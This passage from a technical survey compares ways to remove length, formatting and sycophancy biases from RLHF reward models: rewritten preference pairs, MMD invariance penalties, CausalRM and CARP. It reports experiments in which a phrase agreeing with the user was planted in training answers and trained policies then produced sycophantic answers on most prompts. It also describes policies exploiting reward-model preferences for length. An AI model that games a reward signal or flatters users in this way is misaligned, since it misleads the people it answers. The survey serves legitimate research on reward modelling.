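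Kim and colleagues then looked for pairs in which length seemed to decide the outcome. Suppose a reward model prefers a long answer $A$ to a short answer $B$. If it prefers $B$ once $A$ has been cut to $B$'s length, its preference has flipped. They call a pair length-biased when more than half of its length edits cause a flip, which happened in 47.4% of pairs. They used the length-biased pairs to train a new reward model to prefer $B$ to the shortened $A$, and to prefer $A$ to a version of the same length with worse content. These comparisons gave about 412,000 training pairs.

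A flip doesn't prove that length was the cause. The reward model was small, and a model with noisy preferences will reverse many of them after any edit. Paraphrasing $A$ without changing its length would show how many flips occur for this reason. Shortening may also remove something useful, in which case $B$ is better than the shortened $A$ but not than $A$ itself. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes that content and length can be cleanly separated.

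| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, average | 48.6% | 50.6% |
| RewardBench, Chat | 71.8% | 49.1% |
| RewardBench, Safety | 33.4% | 52.9% |
| Pairs in which people preferred a much shorter answer | 24.9% | 49.3% |

The retrained model no longer chose the longer answer most of the time, but every figure in the last column is close to the 50% that random guessing would give. Kim and colleagues correctly describe the new results as more balanced across categories, though random guessing would also produce balanced results. These benchmarks show that the preference for length has gone, but they provide almost no evidence that the model now prefers better content.

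Retraining looks better when judged by the policies trained against these reward models. With the original reward model, the policy beat a fixed opponent, Llama-2-7B, in 19.0% of comparisons after adjustment for length. With the retrained one, it won 37.2%, and its answers were 45% shorter. Brevity alone can't explain the higher win rate, because a policy trained with ODIN, a method that needs no rewrites, wrote even shorter answers and won only 12.2%. The retrained reward model must therefore have provided some useful information that the benchmarks did not measure. A test on pairs with the same length but different content, written by another model, might show what that information was.

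### When edited data does not help

Research on text classifiers gives reasons to be cautious about all these methods. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, asked whether edited examples are worth more than ordinary ones. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They trained a language model on one of three sets:

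- 1,700 ordinary examples.
- The same 1,700 with edited versions that reversed the correct label, 8,300 in all. Kaushik and colleagues had collected the edits from crowd workers.
- 8,300 ordinary examples.

On a broader collection of texts, models trained on the edited set did better than those trained on the 1,700 examples alone, but no better than those trained on the 8,300 ordinary ones. Small edits repeat most of the original wording, so the edited set contained only about 70% as many distinct four-word sequences. The models trained on it also did worse than those trained on either ordinary set when a test added "and false is not true" to each sentence. In the training data, words such as "not" tended to appear with contradictions, and Huang and colleagues suspect that the edits strengthened this association.

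They concluded that paying people for such edits had no obvious value if an edit took as long as writing a new example. Language models have since made edits very cheap, which weakens the argument about cost but doesn't make the edits more varied.

*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) explains how training on edited pairs can harm a model. Suppose a picture shows two children eating pizza. "The two children are eating something" is true, and an editor makes it false by changing "eating" to "drinking". Every other word now appears once with each label, so a simple model learns that only the verb matters. It then fails when a different edit changes "two" to "three".

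In a simplified mathematical model, they show that edits to some of the relevant features can leave a classifier worse off than no edits at all. Under their assumptions, this happens when the edited features carry less than about 77% of the relevant signal. Their experiments found the same problem. They trained a model on examples in which the edit inserted words, and compared it with one trained on the same number of ordinary examples:

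| Test edits | Ordinary examples | Edits that insert words |
|---|---|---|
| Inserting words | 74.9% | 79.3% |
| Replacing single words | 75.2% | 67.8% |
| Changing numbers and quantities | 74.4% | 66.3% |
| Adding or removing a negation | 69.3% | 55.0% |

Using more kinds of edit improved accuracy on new texts, even when the number of examples stayed the same. Adding more edited data of the existing kinds helped only up to a point, and beyond about 2,000 examples ordinary data did better. Edited data also lowered the accuracy of RoBERTa, the stronger of two language models tested, from 73.8% to 70.0%. BERT's accuracy rose from 59.7% to 60.2%, which is within the noise.

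Later work changed both the edits and the training. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) found that freer rewrites that stayed fairly close to the originals worked better than minimal edits for training sentiment classifiers. *PairCFR* (2024) trains models by comparing examples with one another (contrastive learning) as well as by fitting each one's label.

These studies examine edits that change the correct label, so they apply most directly to content rewrites like those in Crome. If every content rewrite inserts a wrong number, an evaluator may get better at noticing wrong numbers and worse at noticing missing steps. Keeping the original preference pairs in the training set, as Crome does, should limit this problem. Joshi and He contrast label-changing edits with label-preserving ones, which make a model less sensitive to changes that should not matter. Presentation edits can also cause problems.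 Fine-tuning by Bharadwaj and colleagues overcorrected for lists and flattery, an error that tie labels avoid.

The reward-model experiments in this section also lack a comparison with an equal number of new, ordinary examples, the control that made Huang and colleagues' result so clear. For Crome, Gemini would have to compare new pairs of unedited answers until it had produced as many new labels as the rewrites supplied. If a reward model trained on those pairs did equally well, the improvement would be due to Gemini's judgement rather than the rewriting.

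## Penalising dependence on a feature without rewrites

Training on rewritten pairs works only if someone can write the second version, and a faithful one may not exist. For example, a 100-word recipe with no padding can't be cut to 50 words without losing an ingredient or a step. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) give this difficulty as their reason for avoiding rewrites in *Beyond Reward Hacking*. They instead add a distributional penalty to training, which grows when scores are distributed differently across the values of an attribute. The penalty needs only ordinary answers and a record of the attribute for each one, which a program can produce if the attribute is word count.

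The idea comes from Veitch and colleagues, who asked what counterfactual invariance implies for data that contain only one version of each text.

### What invariance implies for ordinary data

An invariant scorer can respond only to $X_Z^{\perp}$, the part of the text that the attribute does not affect. If that part has the same distribution among long and short answers, its scores must too. For example, if half of the long answers and half of the short ones are correct, and the scorer responds only to correctness, the two groups will have the same average score.

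Whether $X_Z^{\perp}$ is evenly distributed depends on how the data arose. Data have a causal direction when the text leads to the label, as when people read an answer and then rate it. They are anti-causal when the label leads to the text, as in MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for which annotators received a label such as "contradiction" and wrote a sentence to fit it.

The attribute and the label can also go together for reasons that have nothing to do with one affecting the other:

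- **Confounding** means that something else affects both. In the earlier example, book reviews are warmer than clothing reviews, and book buyers also click "helpful" more readily.
- **Selection** means that a text's chance of entering the data depends on both. A collection might include only films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies reach that number but only excellent horror films do, horror will go with high ratings in the collection.

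Theorem 3.2 in the paper by Veitch and colleagues gives a condition that every invariant scorer $f$ must meet in each case:

| How the data arose | Condition |
|---|---|
| Anti-causal | $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$ |
| Causal direction, perhaps with confounding but without selection | $f(X) \perp Z$ |
| Causal direction, perhaps with selection but without confounding, and a purely spurious association | $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$ |

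The condition $f(X)\perp Z$ means that knowing an answer's length does not help predict its score. Under $f(X)\perp Z\mid Y$, length may help predict the score overall, but not among answers with the same label. An invariant score depends only on $X_Z^{\perp}$, so if $X_Z^{\perp}$ is independent of $Z$, or independent of $Z$ given $Y$, the score is too.

The examples show why one condition doesn't work for every case. In the film collection, horror films are better than average, so a scorer that ignores genre will still give their reviews higher scores overall. The difference should disappear among films with the same rating. With books and clothes, the difference should instead disappear overall and appear among reviews with the same label. Clothing buyers are harder to please, so a clothing review labelled "helpful" is probably better than a book review with that label. An invariant scorer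 should give it a higher score, which the condition within labels would forbid.

The theorem gives no condition for data with a causal direction and both confounding and selection. Preference data could easily be like this. For example, generous raters might get the questions with long answers (confounding), and developers might then discard long answers with low ratings (selection).

For a protected attribute, these conditions are existing fairness standards. Overall independence is demographic parity, and independence within each label is equalised odds. A useful predictor usually can't satisfy both, so the analyst has to choose between them.

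### From a condition to a penalty

To penalise a violation, a developer needs a number for how much two distributions of scores differ. Veitch and colleagues use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the largest difference in average that any function from a chosen class can find between two distributions $P$ and $Q$. With the usual class of smooth functions, its square is

$$\text{MMD}^2(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}[k(a,a')] + \mathbb{E}[k(b,b')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(a,b)], \qquad k(a,b)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{(a-b)^2}{2h^2}\right).$$

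Here $a$ and $a'$ are independent scores drawn from $P$, and $b$ and $b'$ from $Q$. The function $k$ is 1 for identical scores and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by $h$. The result is large when scores resemble others in their own group more than those in the other group.

With $h=1$, the kernel value $k(0,1)$ is about 0.61. If every long answer scores 1 and every short one scores 0, the squared MMD is $1+1-2\times 0.61\approx 0.79$. If half of each group scores 1 and half scores 0, the squared MMD is zero. If every long answer scores 0.5 and the short ones are split evenly between 0 and 1, the averages are equal but the squared MMD is about 0.04 because the spread differs.

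For an attribute and a label with two values each, the marginal penalty compares all the scores at once:

$$\text{MMD}\big(P(f(X)\mid Z=0),\; P(f(X)\mid Z=1)\big).$$

The conditional penalty makes the comparison separately for each label and adds the results:

$$\sum_{y\in\{0,1\}} \text{MMD}\big(P(f(X)\mid Z=0,Y=y),\; P(f(X)\mid Z=1,Y=y)\big).$$

Developers multiply the penalty by a strength $\lambda$ and add it to the ordinary training loss. They estimate the penalty separately on each batch, so each batch has to contain enough texts of every kind. Veitch and colleagues used batches of 1,024.

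### Does the penalty make a classifier invariant?

A model that meets a condition on ordinary data may still be unstable under edits, so Veitch and colleagues tested for this. They trained the language model BERT with each penalty at a range of strengths and then edited the test texts.

One experiment added a meaningless ending to common words such as "the" in short extracts from clothing reviews, with a different ending for each value of the attribute $Z$. A program could swap the endings to produce an exact counterfactual for every review. The label was whether the review was favourable, and it matched $Z$ in only 30% of the training texts. The data are anti-causal, because people write a review to explain a rating they already have in mind. Swapping the endings changed as few as 1.4% of the predicted labels with the conditional penalty and 2.8% with the marginal penalty. Strong marginal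 penalties also made the classifier much less accurate.

In the other experiments on reviews, the feature was sentiment, with the star rating as a proxy. In the causal task, the classifier predicted whether readers would find a review helpful. In the anti-causal task, it predicted whether the product had the tag "Clothing". To test for invariance, a program replaced favourable adjectives with unfavourable ones and vice versa. In both tasks, the penalty that matched the causal structure made the predictions more stable under these swaps. But in the anti-causal task, the marginal penalty made the classifier more sensitive to them.

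The paper does not explain this result, but the marginal penalty may have taught the classifier to use sentiment. In the training data for that task, 30% of favourable reviews and 70% of unfavourable ones had the clothing tag. A perfect classifier that ignored sentiment would therefore average 0.3 on favourable reviews and 0.7 on unfavourable ones. The penalty pushes these averages together, and the classifier can equalise them by adding 0.4 to the score of every favourable review. To do that, it has to detect sentiment, so swapping the adjectives will change its score.

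The matching penalty also helped when the spurious association in the test data differed from the one in training. Without a penalty, accuracy fell sharply as the association reversed, eventually dropping below chance on the helpfulness task. With the matching penalty, accuracy varied less across test sets but was somewhat lower on data that resembled the training set, where the association was still useful.

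In MNLI, sentences containing words such as "not" are much more likely to be contradictions. The conditional penalty greatly improved accuracy on the combination of label and negation where the classifier had been least accurate. The marginal penalty brought no improvement. When the conditional penalty was too strong, the classifier gave every text the same label.

### When the penalty and the rewrite test disagree

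A constant scorer has a penalty of zero because its scores are the same in every group. A scorer can also have a penalty of zero while responding to the attribute in every text. For example, a scorer might give 1 to long science answers and short history answers, and 0 to short science answers and long history answers. If half the answers of each length are about science and half are about history, half the scores in each length group are 1 and half are 0. The marginal penalty is then zero, even though changing any answer from long to short, or short to long, reverses its score.

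Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that their condition is necessary for invariance but not sufficient. The penalty compares whole distributions, while invariance requires the same prediction for each text and its own counterfactual. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (2023) studies this difference formally and concludes that satisfying the independence conditions gives little assurance that a predictor is close to invariant.

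The opposite disagreement, where the marginal penalty indicates bias but a rewrite test does not, matters more in practice. In one example, 80 of 100 long answers are good, compared with 20 of 100 short ones. A perfect judge of content, which gives every good answer 1 and every bad answer 0, averages 0.8 on long answers and 0.2 on short ones. The marginal penalty counts this gap of 0.6 as bias. A rewrite test shows no bias, because adding or removing padding changes neither an answer's content nor its score. Training with the penalty could even create a bias, since adding 0.6 to every short answer's score would make the averages equal.

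The theorem does not apply to this example if careful writers both write more and make fewer mistakes. Length and correctness would then be correlated even though neither affects the other, but the theorem assumes that $X_Z^{\perp}$ is independent of the attribute apart from any link through the label. Veitch and colleagues name this assumption as the main limitation of their work and say that when it fails, the penalty will discard more information than it should. If the long answers are good because of the detail their length allows, invariance to length is itself too strict, as Theorem 4.4 implies.

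The conditional penalty would not change this judge, because all the good answers score 1 and all the bad ones score 0. But answers with the same "good" or "bad" label can still differ in quality. If the good long answers really are better than the good short ones, the conditional penalty will push their scores together as well.

### Causal reward modelling

Wang, Zhao and colleagues adapted the penalties to reward models. Length has many values, so they sort answers into bins by length and compare every pair of bins:

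$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big] \;+\; \lambda\sum_{m,m'}\text{MMD}(P_m,P_{m'}),$$

where $P_m$ is the distribution of scores in bin $m$. Their conditional version does this separately for the answers that people chose and those they rejected.

A reward model can sometimes reduce this penalty without changing any of its preferences. Suppose the answers to one question have 100 and 200 words, the answers to another have 300 and 400, and the model gives one point per 100 words. Its scores are then 1 and 2 for the first question and 3 and 4 for the second. With one bin for answers under 250 words and another for longer ones, the penalty is large. Subtracting 2 from both scores on the second question gives the two bins the same scores, so the penalty falls to zero. The preference loss does not change, because the longer answer to each question still scores one point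 higher. Narrower bins would detect the remaining dependence on length in this example, and Wang and colleagues used between 10 and 30 bins.

#### The planted phrase

To test for sycophancy, Wang and colleagues took 1,727 examples in which a user suggests an answer but expresses doubt about it. They added "Yes, you are right." to the chosen answer with 80% probability and to the rejected answer with 20% probability. They then trained reward models on this data, trained policies against those reward models, and sampled 50 answers to each test prompt.

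| Reward model | Share of prompts on which all 50 answers were sycophantic |
|---|---|
| Standard | 92.67% |
| Marginal penalty | 62.64% |
| Conditional penalty | 19.78% |

The conditional penalty's better result fits Theorem 3.2, although Wang and colleagues do not use the theorem to explain it. The label determined where the phrase was added, so this part of the data is anti-causal, and the theorem requires independence within each label. As in the length example, 80% of the answers with the phrase were chosen, compared with 20% of those without it. A perfect judge of content would therefore have a marginal penalty but no conditional one.

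The measure may make the improvement look larger than it was, because a policy that used the phrase in 49 of 50 answers would count as a success. If every answer to every prompt had the same independent chance of containing the phrase, the three results would correspond to rates of 99.8%, 99.1% and 96.8%. Prompts probably differ, so the real fall may be much larger. The share of all answers containing the phrase would show the fall directly. In the template, the user also suggests the *correct* answer, so agreeing was accurate. The experiment therefore shows that the penalty can reduce a model's use of a stock phrase, but it does not show whether the penalty stops a model from agreeing with false claims.

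#### Accuracy lost on film reviews

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues removed some reviews so that all the remaining positive ones mentioned a particular concept, such as music. The models had to classify each review as positive or negative. The table gives results for IMDB film reviews, with accuracy averaged over three concepts. A bias of zero means that mentioning the concept did not affect the classification.

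| Reward model | Accuracy without the concept | Accuracy with it | Bias: music | Bias: acting | Bias: comedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.4% | 73.9% | 13.5 | −20.9 | 20.1 |
| Marginal penalty | 87.9% | 88.0% | 9.5 | −13.2 | 12.4 |
| Conditional penalty | 60.6% | 57.6% | 2.9 | −7.7 | 8.0 |

The conditional penalty gave the least bias, but accuracy was 14 to 16 points lower than with standard training. With two equally common labels, guessing would give 50% accuracy and no bias, so some of the reduction in bias may come from the classifier getting worse.

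The other datasets gave different results. On Yelp reviews, both penalties raised accuracy to at least 94%. On Amazon shoe reviews, the conditional penalty raised accuracy for all three concepts, while the marginal one left it unchanged or slightly lowered it. The theorem does not explain these differences, because a perfect judge would have incurred neither penalty. Each review appeared once with the right classification as the chosen answer and once with the wrong one as the rejected answer, so the concept was equally common in both groups. Wang and colleagues leave the trade-off for future work.

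#### Length and discrimination

For length, they trained many policies with different settings. Those trained with either penalty tended to do better than those trained with a standard reward model and an explicit deduction for length. Stronger penalties also made the reward model rank shorter answers higher. This shows that the preference for length weakened, but not whether it disappeared or reversed. Pairs with the same content but different lengths would test that.

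The test for discrimination is closer to a paired rewrite, because its questions differ only in a person's age, gender and race. The trained policy's average discrimination score fell from 0.121 with the standard reward model to 0.084 with the conditional penalty and 0.058 with the marginal one. But the gender score rose from 0.181 to 0.264 with the conditional penalty when only a name suggested the person's gender.

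#### Choosing the strength

A scorer that gives every response the same score incurs no penalty, so a strong enough penalty will always look successful if judged only by the dependence it penalises. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) shows this with a different penalty on dependence. A strength of 0.1 had too little effect. At 1, bias fell substantially and accuracy on RewardBench was highest. At 10, measured bias was lowest, but accuracy dropped significantly. Developers should therefore test both bias and accuracy when choosing the strength, preferably including content edits in the tests.

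### Splitting the representation

A distributional penalty works only on attributes that someone has named and recorded. ODIN has the same limitation. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) describes ODIN as splitting the reward into a quality part and a length part, then discarding the length part when training a policy. Two methods from 2026 try to separate content from presentation without a list of attributes.

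#### CausalRM

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, January 2026) presents CausalRM. A standard reward model turns a question and answer into a list of numbers, $h$, and calculates the score from it. CausalRM first converts $h$ into two shorter lists, $z^{c}$ and $z^{nc}$, and calculates the score only from $z^{c}$, which has 128 numbers and is meant to hold what should affect the score. $z^{nc}$ has 512 numbers and is meant to hold everything else.

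Several training terms are meant to sort the information into the right list:

- The usual preference loss makes $z^{c}$ useful for predicting which answer people chose.
- A limit on the information in each list discourages the model from keeping more than it needs.
- A reconstruction term requires the two lists together to reproduce $h$, so that the model can't simply discard what it leaves out of $z^{c}$.
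- An adversary, a small extra predictor, tries to identify the chosen answer from $z^{nc}$ alone. The rest of the model learns to make it fail.

It is not obvious why this should remove a spurious attribute. If longer answers usually win in the training data, length helps to predict the winner. The adversary then removes both length and correctness from $z^{nc}$, and the preference loss pulls both into $z^{c}$. The limit on information may then remove length from $z^{c}$, but it does not distinguish length from correctness.

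Yang and colleagues prove that a learned list can recover the right information, but they further assume that the data come from several environments in which the spurious features vary, and that the list has the same distribution in all of them. Their training procedure uses one dataset with no record of environments, so the proof does not guarantee that the trained model has separated the two kinds of information.

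The results are nevertheless good. The table shows how often each reward model ranked pairs correctly. Unlike CausalRM, ODIN and the MMD penalty required someone to specify which attribute to control.

| Test | Standard | ODIN | MMD penalty | CausalRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, similar to the training data | 67.9% | 68.8% | 69.3% | 70.1% |
| Maths, other collections | 83.0% | 83.2% | 83.6% | 85.6% |
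| Dialogue with a planted phrase | 59.2% | 66.7% | 67.1% | 70.6% |

In the last test, Yang and colleagues added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the winning answers and 20% of the losing ones in the training data. In the test data, they added it to each answer with a probability of 30%, whether the answer had won or lost. Compared with training and testing on clean data, the standard model lost 11.4 points of accuracy and CausalRM lost 1.7. Removing the adversary lowered CausalRM's accuracy by a further 3.3 points, so the adversary helps in practice, though it is unclear why.

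They tested invariance to length without rewrites by grouping correct maths solutions by length, averaging the scores in each group and measuring how much those averages varied. The standard deviation was 0.03 for CausalRM, 0.09 for the MMD penalty and 0.12 for ODIN. This test has the same weakness as the penalties, because the scorer that treats science and history in opposite ways would pass it perfectly.

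The CausalRM experiments did use paired edits to test content, changing only the final answer in 700 correct maths solutions and 700 wrong ones. When a right answer became wrong, CausalRM's score fell 86.1% of the time, compared with 65.0% for the standard model. When a wrong answer became right, CausalRM's score rose 86.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the standard model. A matching test that changed a solution's length but kept its final answer would measure how much each model's score depends on length.

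#### CARP

In April 2026, *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* introduced CARP, which is based on the idea that a reader can infer the question from a relevant answer. For example, someone who reads that the Earth's rotation carries each place into and out of sunlight can guess that the question was about night and day. Praise for the user or a long introduction doesn't help the reader guess the question.

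The method trains a decoder to reconstruct a numerical representation of the question from the answer. Its error, $s$, is low when the answer closely reflects the question. This error then enters the loss for the reward model:

$$-\log\sigma\big((r_w-r_l)+k\,(s_w-s_l)\big),$$

where $w$ and $l$ mark the winner and loser. If the reward model is flexible enough, training it this way gives the ordinary reward minus $k$ times the error. CARP therefore splits the answer in theory, into a part that reflects the question and a part that does not, but it leaves the reward model's own representation whole.

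The decoder's training set has four answers to each of 20,000 questions, three of them from different language models, to help the decoder ignore presentation. Quirks that vary between answers should average out, but habits that the models share may not, and habits that go with a kind of question, such as numbered lists in instructions, will not. The supporting theorems rule out habits that go with a kind of question by assuming that presentation is independent of the question.

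The decoder gave the original answer a lower error than a longer or more flattering rewrite in 87.7% of 300 pairs. But it favoured the answer people chose over the one they rejected only 48.7% of the time, no better than guessing. It therefore measures something different from quality, and the reward model still has to learn quality from the preference data.

With a 9-billion-parameter model, CARP raised overall accuracy on RewardBench from 83.2% to 86.8%, compared with 85.9% for RRM, the method that pairs answers with unrelated questions. With a 2-billion-parameter model, RRM scored 75.5% and CARP 74.5%.

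CARP's invariance test used GPT-4o-mini to make answers longer and then shorten the longer versions. On these pairs, the standard 9-billion-parameter reward model scored 24.6% and CARP scored 48.0%, close to the 50% expected of a model with no preference. The paper does not make clear whether choosing the longer or the shorter version counted as correct, so the direction of the standard model's bias is uncertain. CARP also preferred the longer version to one that drifted off topic 64.2% of the time, compared with 50.0% for the standard model.

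Rewarding answers for reflecting the question causes trouble when the question is harmful, because a refusal can look off topic. CARP therefore switches off its extra term when the winning answer's error exceeds the losing answer's by more than a set amount. Even so, the 2-billion-parameter model's accuracy on Safety fell from 83.2% to 79.1%, and it fell to 65.7% when the cut-off was set too high to have much effect. The method also can't detect false claims, because an answer that says the Sun circles the Earth reflects the question about night and day as clearly as the correct answer does.

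### Reweighting the training pairs

Another way to avoid rewrites is to change how much each existing training pair counts. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang and colleagues set these weights by estimating how each pair affects a reward model's performance on a benchmark. This raised accuracy on RM-Bench's Hard comparisons by 14.2 points, averaged over five runs, and preserved overall accuracy. The same weights also worked on smaller and larger models in the same family, and partly on a Llama model.

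Accuracy fell on one set of safety questions. Because the method gives every training pair a weight, the researchers could trace the fall to a small class of pairs and confirm the cause by removing them. The other methods don't provide such a direct way to find the source of a side effect. But reweighting depends on a benchmark that reveals the bias, so someone must first make a suitable set of test pairs.

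### Comparing the four repairs

| Repair | What the developer must know | Data needed | What it guarantees | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data augmentation | Which edits should change the label and which should not | Rewrites with correct labels, or answers matched with unrelated questions | Nothing about individual scores | The rewrites keep the spurious pattern, add a new one or get the wrong label |
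| Consistency penalty | Which edits should leave the score unchanged | An answer and its rewrite, with no label for the rewrite | At zero, equal scores on the training pairs, but not on new texts or edits | The model learns to ignore content that the rewriter dropped |
| Distributional penalty | The attribute, and how it came to be associated with the label | Ordinary answers with the attribute recorded | At zero, a necessary condition for invariance, if the causal assumptions hold | The wrong penalty adds bias or removes useful information, and a zero penalty can hide a bias |
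| Split representation | No list of attributes, but content and presentation must be separable | Ordinary preference pairs, plus several answers per question for CARP | Separation only under assumptions that real data may not meet | A spurious feature that predicts the label stays in the score |

None of these studies compares all four methods under the same conditions. Wu and colleagues compared augmentation with a consistency penalty, Yang and colleagues compared CausalRM with ODIN and the MMD penalty, and the CARP paper compared its method with RRM. The studies used different base models, training data and tests, so a gain of three points in one can't be compared with a gain of two in another. A fair comparison would train the same base model on the same preference pairs with each method. It would then test presentation and content separately, using edits from a rewriter that none of the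 methods had used in training.

Until someone runs that comparison, the choice depends mostly on what a developer can edit. If a program can change the attribute exactly, as with bold type, a consistency penalty is the most direct fix because it acts on the two scores that should match. If the attribute is easy to record but hard to rewrite, a distributional penalty makes more sense, provided the developer knows how the labels arose. Split representations are most attractive when nobody knows which attribute to fix, but not knowing the attribute also makes it harder to tell whether they have worked.
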